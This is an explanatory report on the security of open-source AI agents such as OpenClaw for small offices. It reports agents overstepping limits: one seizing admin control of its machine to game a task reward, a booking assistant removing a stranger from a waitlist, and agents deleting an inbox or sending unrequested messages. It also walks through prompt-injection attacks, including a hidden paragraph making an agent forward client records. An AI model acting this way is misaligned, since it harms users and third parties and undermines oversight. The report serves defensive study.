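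These figures all describe the best open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre processors that a small office is unlikely to own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. An office that runs everything on its own desktop machine can therefore expect its model to be further behind the frontier than the best open-weight models are.

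Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. The simulation had no defenders and was deliberately built so that an attack could succeed, so a real network may be harder. But many small offices have no active defenders either, and an agent installed on an office computer already has initial access.

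OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have abilities comparable to the models in its incident. If open-weight models continue to trail frontier models by four to seven months, the lag AISI reports, they will match the hacking skills of July's frontier models between November 2026 and February 2027. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026, so the date could easily be later.

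### How easily outsiders can hijack open-weight agents

In most offices, an agent is more likely to follow a stranger's instructions than to break into a server on its own initiative. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a shared document. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, and others call it indirect prompt injection.

Early results for open-weight models were poor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The US Commerce Secretary used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so some readers may suspect a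 slant.

CAISI's later findings on GLM-5.2, also a Chinese model, make that suspicion less convincing. In July 2026 CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on the model through emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to develop new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This second test covered only one attack goal and one route of attack, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

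Part of the remaining gap may come from safeguards around the closed models. CAISI tested the closed models with the protections the public gets, including any classifiers, and tested the open-weight models with nothing added. That comparison is fair for a deployer choosing between a hosted model and one it runs itself, but it does not show that the open-weight models themselves are less cautious.

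Closed models can also be hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each model. Some models resisted much better than others, but more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that worked on a resistant model were also likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. An attack that gets past a leading hosted model may therefore also work on a small office's model.

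An open-weight model is the better choice for an organisation that mainly wants to keep its data in-house or use the same model for years. A leading hosted model currently looks better for an agent that reads a lot of mail from strangers. The choice between particular models can matter as much as the choice between open and closed, as the difference between DeepSeek's 2025 models and GLM-5.2 shows.

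### Do failures in cyber tests matter for office work?

A sceptical deployer could object that the developers' incidents happened during hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and that nobody runs a mailbox agent that way. SecurityWeek quotes AISI making a similar point about unsanctioned actions in its own testing, which occurred "in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use". OpenAI says the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype it never meant to release.

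The argument about reduced safeguards is weaker for a self-run agent than for a finished product. A practice that runs OpenClaw with an open-weight model lacks the production safeguards that OpenAI's test agents also lacked, unless it has added substitutes. If it uses a hosted model, it usually keeps the classifiers, but they won't flag most office mistakes.

The argument about the tasks is stronger. A model told to exploit software is already looking for weaknesses and is only one step from exploiting the wrong system, while an agent sorting invoices isn't looking for weaknesses at all. Small offices also don't run tens of thousands of agents at once or let them work on impossible problems for days. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often an office agent will overstep.

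But some of the same behaviour appeared outside hacking tests. The agent that tried to get online through Artifactory on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet. In another training task, OpenAI told an agent to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time. The site had no setting for this, so the agent searched its surroundings and found that its browser had administrator rights. It used them to give itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a reward for completing the task.

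OpenAI found this kind of probing especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty. Such conditions are common in offices, where passwords expire, links break and colleagues forget to share folders. These examples come from models still in training, and a released model has usually had more correction, but OpenAI also had incidents with a model it was using internally. It paused that model's internal deployment and rebuilt its monitoring to consider where a series of actions was leading, as well as whether each action was allowed. A harness that checks tool calls one at a time would miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps.

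The developers' failures are good evidence that a capable model may try to get around an obstacle and that its training will not always stop it, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens in an office or how much damage it would do. A deployer does not need those figures to decide whether some protection outside the model is worthwhile. Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, but that the damage a failure could do has grown because agents are more capable and have more access. It now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year ago.

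A small deployer cannot retrain its model and often cannot tell how reliable the model's restraint is, but it can decide what the agent has access to. Its most defensible assumption is that the model's restraint should not be the only barrier between the agent and serious harm, whether the agent oversteps on its own, obeys a hostile email or makes a mistake. If the practice tells its agent never to send email, it is relying on the model to comply. Removing the agent account's permission to send email adds a second barrier that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

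## What has gone wrong with open-source agents in use?

Most of the documented trouble with open-source agents has involved malicious add-ons, flaws in the harness, and control panels that owners left open to the internet. Agents have also taken actions that nobody asked for, which is closer to what happened in the developers' tests. Nearly all the evidence concerns OpenClaw, whose popularity attracts both attackers and researchers. Much of it dates from the first four months of 2026, and people still repeat several of the figures without giving their dates or explaining what they count.

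### Malicious skills

A hostile author can use a skill's text to direct the agent, and any code included with the skill runs with the agent's access. But in the largest campaign researchers found on ClawHub, the attackers mainly tried to trick the person installing the skill.

The security company Koi discovered that campaign when it audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) is the first source of the widely repeated figure of 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to come from a single campaign. Underhill (2026) reported the audit on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, so Koi had carried it out by then.

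The 335 skills came with professional-looking instructions to install another program first. On a Mac, that program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and documents. Users ran the program themselves, so restricting the agent's permissions would not have prevented the theft.

Other attackers hid their code better. Two skills for a betting market contained what looked like working search functions, but each search also ran a hidden command that gave an outsider control of the machine. Another skill, presented as a weather tool, sent the file containing the agent's keys to an outside address. Users who briefly tried the betting skills would probably have been reassured, because the harmful code ran alongside the feature they wanted.

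Most of the skills would not have interested an accountancy practice. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities, but it also found 17 skills that the practice might well look for, which claimed to connect an agent to Gmail, Google Calendar and similar office services.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills found had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%. Koi had sent ClawHub its first list for removal, so if the 824 include skills already taken down, the malicious share of the skills still available was lower.

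Both counts measure what attackers uploaded, and Koi does not report how many people installed it. The attackers published many near-identical copies under slightly different names, which raises the count but not necessarily the number of victims. Koi also sells protection against such software, so it has a reason to stress the danger. But it published the names of all 341 skills in its first count, so others could check them.

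### Flaws in OpenClaw itself

A harness can put its owner at risk even without a malicious add-on. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories (notices of security flaws) that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April, and compares them with the 190 in a first count from February.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in February count | Advisories by 15 April | Share in April |
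|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, the central program that accepts connections and passes messages on | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Material the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |

The gateway had the most flaws and the most serious ones, with seven rated critical and 47 rated high. Every other part of OpenClaw depends on the gateway, so an intruder who takes it over can reach whatever the agent can.

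The messaging flaws had a common cause. OpenClaw connects to 15 messaging platforms, and each connection had its own code for checking whether a sender was on the owner's approved list. Several of these checks relied on account details that the sender could change. In the accountancy practice, a stranger might therefore have impersonated a partner and given the agent orders.

The rules on commands were weak because OpenClaw judged each command by its wording, and the same command can be written in several ways. The sandbox's strength depended on the settings of the container software underneath, which many owners would not know how to check. Version 2.0 still does not switch the sandbox on automatically.

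Only 11 advisories concerned the material that the model reads. This count can understate the danger of prompt injection, because an advisory usually describes a mistake that a programmer can correct, and a model's tendency to obey hostile text is not a mistake in OpenClaw's code. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one malicious skill that worked entirely through the text the model read, so the harness's rules on commands did not apply.

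They also show that an outsider could combine three flaws, none of them rated critical, to run code on the owner's machine without logging in. An office that installed updates only for critical flaws could therefore have remained open to a complete takeover. They found this by studying the code and its fixes, and they do not report that anyone used the combination against a real victim.

The total of 470 advisories is high partly because people were looking closely. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, and Suwansathit and colleagues link the later growth to a wider group of researchers and a better process for reporting flaws. A less popular harness with ten advisories may simply have had fewer people examining it. The pace was still a problem for owners. Researchers filed 150 advisories in the last twelve days of February, so an office that installed updates once a month could have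 spent weeks running code with many known flaws.

### Installations open to the internet

An owner who wants to reach an agent from anywhere can rent a cheap server and put OpenClaw's control panel on the public internet. Cruz's study for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, explains how people do this despite OpenClaw's warnings. During setup, the owner chooses whether OpenClaw accepts connections from the same machine only, from a private network or from any network. If the owner allows connections from any network, OpenClaw blocks outside visitors by default, but the owner can remove that check by changing a single setting.

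Another common workaround is to put a second program in front of OpenClaw. Every visitor then appears to be on the same machine as OpenClaw, which can leave the panel with no login. Without the second program, OpenClaw requires a password or token from outside visitors, but it accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

Researchers disagree about whether OpenClaw is open to the internet by default. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) says the software accepts only local connections unless the setting is changed. SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* says it accepts outside connections by default, and blames this for much of the exposure. The setup question that Cruz describes may explain part of the disagreement. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way to classify agents, attributes the exposure to container settings, cloud hosting and deliberate choices by owners. Owners should therefore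 check the setting rather than rely on either account.

The consequences of a break-in depend on what the owner has connected to the agent. Someone who broke into the accountancy practice's agent could read the client inbox, look up tax records and copy any credentials stored on the machine. If the agent had permission to send email, the intruder could also write to clients in the practice's name.

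### Why the counts of exposed installations differ

The best-known estimates all date from a period of about two weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) dates SecurityScorecard's report to 9 February. The highest February figure comes from *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, which also credits SecurityScorecard.

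| Count | First source | Period in 2026 | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,639 | Censys | 31 January | Control panels with one of two page titles |
| More than 30,000 | Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations seen at any time in the period, on OpenClaw's usual network port |
| 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | By 9 February | Installations recognised by OpenClaw's icon |
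| More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, through a press article | February | A later running total |

The 30,000 installations Cruz counted were never all online at once. People were setting up and deleting agents, and a server that lasted one afternoon counted the same in his total as one that ran for the whole period. He also missed any installation that used a different port. Censys counted installations on a single date, but searched only for the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, just as owners were starting to install the renamed OpenClaw.

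Much of the growth in installations that SecurityScorecard says it watched in real time may have come from a change in its search method. The company found 24,034 installations when it searched by page title, and 40,214 when it later searched by icon. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 showed an active control panel, slightly fewer than the total from the first search.

Installations, internet addresses and owners also have to be counted separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the 40,214 installations shared 28,663 addresses. SecurityScorecard updates its public totals every 15 minutes, so articles published a few hours apart can cite it for different figures. This probably explains why both 40,214 and 135,000 were in circulation, though the difference is too large to attribute confidently to new installations.

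Later estimates differ even more. According to Claw Times (2026), Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks searched Censys' data during an interview in March and found nearly 500,000 installations, up from 230,000 a week earlier. An essay on longform.social gives a figure of 63,070 for 31 March, also from Censys' data, after a closer check of which software was running. A fall of that size within days is unlikely, so the two searches probably counted different things. Both figures are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the January and February scans.

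*ASTELD* repeats the figure of 500,000 and adds that more than 15,000 installations were directly open to takeover. SecurityScorecard had already published a figure of 15,200 in February. If the 15,000 came from that figure, dividing it by 500,000 would give a misleadingly low risk of about 3%.

### Exposed does not mean compromised

A scan shows that a control panel can be reached from the internet, but not that a stranger can get past the login or has done so. Censys found that most of the panels it reached still required a token. SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of installations as open to takeover through known flaws, while Infosecurity Magazine's report on the same research described 63% as vulnerable. Either share would be serious, but both measure possible break-ins rather than confirmed ones.

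Infosecurity Magazine reported that attackers were already gaining access, citing 549 exposed installations that SecurityScorecard had linked to "prior breach activity". The figure is poor evidence that anyone broke into an agent. SecurityScorecard counts an installation as linked if the organisation hosting it appears in records of past breaches, and that organisation is often a large cloud company from which the owner rents space. On SecurityScorecard's own page, the number of linked installations has since risen to 53,300, more than the 42,900 exposed addresses listed beside it.

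There is better evidence of attempted attacks. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy installation and recorded the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried to manipulate the model, but the more skilled ones ignored it and attacked the gateway directly, using commands that matched OpenClaw's code. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* quotes Jeremy Turner, the company's head of threat intelligence, predicting that criminals would assemble exposed agents into a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one controller. He did not report that this had happened.

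Installations that scanners do not find can also be vulnerable. One of the flaws OpenClaw fixed in January let an attacker take over an agent that accepted only local connections, provided its owner clicked a malicious link.

### Actions nobody asked for

An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported that an AI assistant had interfered with a gym's booking system while trying to reserve classes for its user. According to ASD (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the system to book further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it.

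ASD treats the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with what the user wanted. The user asked for a place in a class, and removing a competitor helped to get one. A person would normally understand that the request didn't include tampering with other people's bookings, but the agent acted as though anything the system permitted was acceptable. The gym's software presumably had a weakness too, since it let a customer's assistant change a stranger's booking. Some of the harm fell on the stranger, who hadn't chosen to use an agent.

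ASD doesn't name the software, so the case is not evidence about open-source agents in particular. But OpenClaw users have also described their agents doing things they hadn't asked for. In February Jack Luo, a computer science student, discovered that his agent had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening potential matches. He had told it to explore its capabilities and join platforms made for agents, but not explicitly to look for a partner. His instructions were broad enough to make the result understandable, though he said the profile did not represent him accurately.

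The reported losses are more serious when an agent has access to something its owner needs. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) cite a Times of India report in which a director at Meta said that OpenClaw had deleted her entire inbox. They also quote a user who had connected an agent to the messaging services Discord and Telegram and complained that it sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Tokens are the fragments of text by which providers usually charge.

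These cases probably have several causes. A faulty stopping rule would be enough to explain the overnight loop, while the messages could have come from a misunderstood setting or from someone else with access to the account. Short Reddit posts rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause. The reports establish that owners encounter unwanted actions during ordinary use, but not how often, because people rarely post about tasks that an agent completed without incident.

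### What users and maintainers report

The October 2026 study by Akhond and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find patterns in such reports. The researchers collected more than 25,000 posts from January to July across 13 Reddit forums connected with OpenClaw. Two open-weight models screened the posts, and people read all 1,218 that both models flagged, keeping 162 that described a concrete security concern. The researchers also took 358 issues with a security label from OpenClaw's GitHub page and kept 180. Two reviewers judged each item independently, and a third settled any disagreement.

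The researchers then matched the reports to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and identified 521 weaknesses of 59 types. One report can contain several. The 162 Reddit posts account for 329 weaknesses, about two each, and the 180 GitHub issues account for the other 192.

Access problems made up 35.3% of the total. These include open gateways, weak logins and agents with broader permissions than their owners intended. Exposure of private data came next, at 18.4%, followed by failures to separate untrusted material from instructions or commands, at 16.7%. Unsafe skills, plugins and other outside code accounted for 11.7%. Runaway use of resources, as in the overnight loop, made up 3.5%.

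These percentages describe what people reported, not how often each harm occurs. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that an attacker could exploit each weakness, and they acknowledge that public posts may overrepresent visible failures and leave out company installations and unnoticed failures. Some of the posts they quote are not first-hand accounts, so a frightening news story can add to the count without anyone suffering a loss. One post repeats a claim about more than 900 open gateways, and another warns of what a malicious email "could" do.

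The GitHub issues are better evidence than the Reddit posts that particular flaws existed, because they usually contain more technical detail and the maintainers had dealt with many of them. When the researchers collected the issues, 137 of the 180 were closed. The Reddit posts are more useful for learning how people set up their agents, which readers cannot learn from the code alone.

Akhond and colleagues also extracted 543 suggested remedies from the comments on the Reddit posts. The most common was limiting the agent's access (27%), ahead of isolating it from other systems (17%). Commenters mostly recommended ordinary security measures that do not depend on the model, though a remedy's popularity does not show that it works.

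Poorly protected access is the best-supported common problem, based on the study and the internet scans together. Three companies using different methods found tens of thousands of reachable installations, though their totals disagree. Malicious skills were also common on ClawHub in February, but without installation figures it is impossible to say whether they harmed dozens of owners or thousands. One Reddit post claims that "real devs" installed a skill that stole their login keys. The claim is plausible, but it does not show how many owners were harmed.

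The evidence for the more elaborate attacks comes mainly from researchers. Suwansathit and colleagues worked out how several OpenClaw flaws could combine, and CAISI's competition showed that hostile text can hijack every model it tested, but neither measured how often criminals use such attacks against offices. Unrequested actions by agents have affected real users, although the only evidence is individual accounts. The accountancy practice should therefore deal with its control panel and its choice of skills before it addresses a rare chain of software flaws. It should still take unrequested actions seriously, because the gym's assistant harmed someone else when no attacker or hacking test was involved.

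## Can an agent be stopped from obeying hostile instructions in what it reads?

Nobody has yet found a way to make a model immune to prompt injection, in which attackers hide hostile instructions in material the model reads. But developers have made some of their newest models much harder to hijack, and a deployer can set up an agent so that a successful attack does little damage.

### Why a model follows instructions in an email

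Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written booking system stores whatever a customer types in the name field as a name, even if it looks like a command. But a language model receives the harness's base prompt, the practice's instructions and a client's email as one stream of text, and any of that text can affect what it does next.

The harness labels each piece of text with its source, such as the user or a tool. Developers train their models to give some labels more weight than others, but this is a learned tendency, and a model can still follow an instruction from the wrong source. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for people who build agents, describes prompt injection as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all large language models.

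Telling the agent to ignore every request in an email would not work, because dealing with requests is its job. It should help a client who asks for a copy of her own tax return, but refuse if she asks for somebody else's. The right response depends on what she is entitled to see, which the wording of an email often doesn't reveal.

Suppose the accountancy practice, to save time, lets its agent send email without a check. An email that appears to come from a client asks when her tax is due. Further down, a paragraph written as a note from a partner asks the agent to forward several other clients' records to an outside address. The harness adds the whole email to the prompt. If the model treats the paragraph as a genuine instruction, it requests the record-lookup tool for each client and then the email tool. Every request has the correct form, so the schema check passes, and the tools accept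 the practice's valid credentials. The agent then answers the question about the due date, and the staff see an ordinary reply.

Attackers can make an agent do harm while its final answer looks ordinary. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the public hijacking competition that CAISI also described. In most scenarios, contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. They succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, or 3%. In one scenario, an agent sorting mail marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. An accountancy practice could miss a filing date this way without any data leaving the office.

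### Attacks on a working OpenClaw installation

The measurements closest to the practice's situation come from Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and used test accounts to connect it to real services, including Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks with each of five models. The attacks had five goals, such as sending a summary of the inbox to an outsider or switching off the server's firewall. An attack counted as a success only if the hostile text affected the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

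| Where the agent met the hostile text | Attacks per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Documents on the server | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Links to outside code | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public web notes | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
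| All attacks | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The bottom row depends on how many attacks the researchers chose to run through each channel, so the email row is more relevant to an office that uses its agent only for email. In that row, the choice of model made a large difference, with attacks succeeding ten times in 50 against GPT-5.3-Codex and once in 50 against Claude Opus 4.6. But the samples are small, and a model with a true attack success rate of 8% would still do at least as well as Opus 4.6 did about one time in twelve.

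The group-chat result stems from how OpenClaw labelled messages. Zhao and colleagues found that it gave messages from any group member the same label as the user's own, but labelled emails and web pages as tool results. Even a stranger who could not message the agent directly could therefore give it orders through a shared group. They tested OpenClaw before version 2.0, so a deployer should check whether this still happens. Until the practice has checked, it should keep its agent out of any group that includes outsiders, and it would lose very little by doing so.

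### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of hostile text and reward it for continuing with the user's task. The deployer pays nothing extra for this protection.

The best published results are for Claude Opus 5. Its system card, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, gives results on 1,130 attacks that the security company Gray Swan collected in a further round of its competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers helped to build the test. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards, while its competitors' models may have had some.

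Success against a fixed collection of attacks can be misleading, because a real attacker can change the text until it works. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed new attacks against 12 published defences. One was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers had reported that 2% of attacks on a standard test succeeded, but an automated search for better attacks raised that to 96%. For two defences that relied on special wording in the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

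Opus 5 still did well in Anthropic's newer tests, which include attackers that adapt. When an automated attacker practised directly on tests in which the model operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of its attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The rate was similar in programming tests, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The attacker in the programming tests had practised on older models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

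Results also vary between models from the same developer and between settings for the same model. In tests with a web browser, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 and 29.7% against Claude Mythos 5. VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted programming test, but a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen. Deployers should therefore look for results from the setting where their agent will work.

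Training can make a model less useful if it makes the model too suspicious. In a benchmark adapted from a well-known prompt injection test, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspected that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so it would probably refuse far less often in an ordinary office.

### What a 1 per cent success rate means over 500 messages

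If each hostile message has a 1% chance of success, 500 messages will produce five successes on average. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. Cutting each message's chance of success to 0.2% reduces the average to one success, but the chance of at least one is still about 63%.

This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is not quite true. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against that model. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 38% after ten tries and 99% after 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, presumably because some attacks keep failing however often the attacker repeats them. The calculation therefore overstates the risk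 from repeated attempts, but the measured risk was still about 13 times as high after 100 attempts as after one.

A small practice may never receive 500 emails aimed at its agent. Dziemian and colleagues also regard their rates as an upper bound, because they gave contestants advantages that a stranger would usually lack, such as seeing the conversation and knowing the exact action to aim for. But an attacker can send one message to 500 offices as easily as to one. Even at a 1% success rate, the attacker can expect to get into five of them.

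### Filters that look for hostile text

A filter is a classifier that checks text before the agent's main model reads it. If the filter flags an email as hostile, the harness can withhold the email or send it to a person for review.

Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attackers could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Few outsiders could see that on an office's own system, but an outsider could download a published filter and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping crude attacks.

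Many of the successful attacks resembled routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop genuine notes. This is a particular problem for an accountancy practice, whose clients, banks and lenders often write to ask for financial records.

A harness can also check what the model tries to do after reading the text. Anthropic combines both checks in its auto mode feature. In Anthropic's browser tests, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 11 of 129 scenarios to none. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about this result but notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero out of 129 is an excellent result, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. Auto mode is also part of Anthropic's own products, so a practice that uses Opus 5 through OpenClaw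 should not count on having it.

Zhao and colleagues built a comparable plugin for OpenClaw. It looks for suspicious phrases in incoming text, then uses fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the plugin reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.2% to zero. In ordinary tasks, it interrupted 1% of 899 tool calls, sending eight to a person and blocking one. The results would probably be worse elsewhere, because the researchers wrote seven of the rules for the accounts and files in their own test. They warn against treating the plugin as general protection and say interruptions may increase in an office with more sensitive material.

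### Designs that limit what hostile text can change

Training and filters depend on recognising an attack. A deployer can instead assume that some hostile text will get through, and design the agent so that this text can't determine its next action. Simon Willison's "Dual LLM" design does this by having one model read only the trusted user's request and decide which tools to use, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material.

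*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, a working version of this idea. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026), the planning model writes a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. Separate software then runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and can check it against security rules before every tool call.

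Suppose a partner asks an agent with this design to answer the client's question about her tax. The planning model might write a program with four steps:

1. Fetch the client's latest email.
2. Ask the reading model which quarter she means.
3. Look up the amount that this client owes for that quarter.
4. Save a draft reply to the address in her file.

The hostile paragraph reaches only the reading model. It could make that model return the wrong quarter, but it cannot add a step that opens other clients' records or sends them anywhere.

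Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to others. They ran 949 hostile cases with each of five models, and the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. For the older GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, but no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, which suggests that the attacks were not very strong. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also helped design CaMeL. Still, CaMeL's protection comes from the program's fixed steps, so improving an attack's wording should help less against it than against a filter.

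In every attack that still succeeded, one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, which treated the text as a trusted request. When the researchers made agents pass such text separately as data, no attacks succeeded. The practice would face the same problem if its inbox agent summarised each email and passed the summary to a second agent as an instruction.

CaMeL makes agents noticeably less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, the share that agents completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points with the two strongest models. The agent has to settle its plan before it sees the material, so it can answer a tax question set in advance but struggles with "do whatever this client asks". Someone also has to specify the exact format of every tool's results beforehand, and a ten-person practice would probably need to hire a programmer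 to do that.

The organisation could get some of the benefit more cheaply. The agent that reads the email could return only a client number and one choice from a short list, such as "amount due", "payment date" or "other". Ordinary code would then find the answer and put it into a standard reply, and staff would handle everything marked "other". This would take some programming and would only help with routine questions.

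### The rule of two and the "lethal trifecta"

A deployer can also reduce the harm by deciding which abilities an agent may have at the same time. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection. Meta extended the idea in its Agents Rule of Two, which allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

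- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, Meta says a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent and approve its actions. Samsen Knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, a page of notes comparing the ideas, explains that Willison's version covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers harmful changes such as altered files and unwanted purchases. The email about a contract deadline shows why the wider version is useful, since the attacker needed only to change how the agent handled a message.

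The accountancy practice's original arrangement satisfies Meta's rule. The agent reads mail from strangers and opens client records, but it can only save drafts, which a member of staff checks before sending. If the practice lets the agent send replies unchecked, the agent will have all three properties, and the practice will have to remove one to comply again.

An organisation that uses an agent to answer clients' email could restrict it to messages from known clients. Staff would then have to handle new enquiries, and some risk would remain because criminals sometimes take over a client's mailbox. Alternatively, the organisation could remove the agent's access to client records. The agent could still answer general questions about deadlines and fees, but it could no longer do its main job of answering questions about how much a particular client owes.

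Restricting where the agent can send email looks better. The practice could let it reply only to the address on file for the client whose record it has opened, which would stop the attack in the example without anyone reading each reply. Letting it email any client's address would be easier to set up, but one client could then trick the agent into sending her another client's records.

The rule is harder to apply than it looks because an agent can have more ways to send data out than its owner realises. If it can open any web address, for example, hostile text can make it include private data in the address it requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even an agent in a sandbox can send out sensitive data in a plausible message if the sandbox permits email. Anthropic lists filling in forms and downloading files among the browser actions an attacker could exploit. The practice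 therefore has to check every tool, including those that seem only to read.

The rule also does not cover harm that can occur without all three properties. Meta says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. A hostile email could still cause an agent to put the wrong bank details into a draft, and a busy member of staff might approve it. Meta also accepts that the rule is a poor fit for some useful agents, such as those that work in the background, where stopping for approval is disruptive.

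Memory causes another difficulty, because Meta's limit applies to each session separately. If the harness saves notes from Monday's email, hostile text in those notes could reach an agent without email access on Thursday. The practice can start a new session for each message and stop those sessions from writing to memory, but its agent will then forget anything useful a client has told it.

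## Why are smaller organisations more exposed, and who bears the loss?

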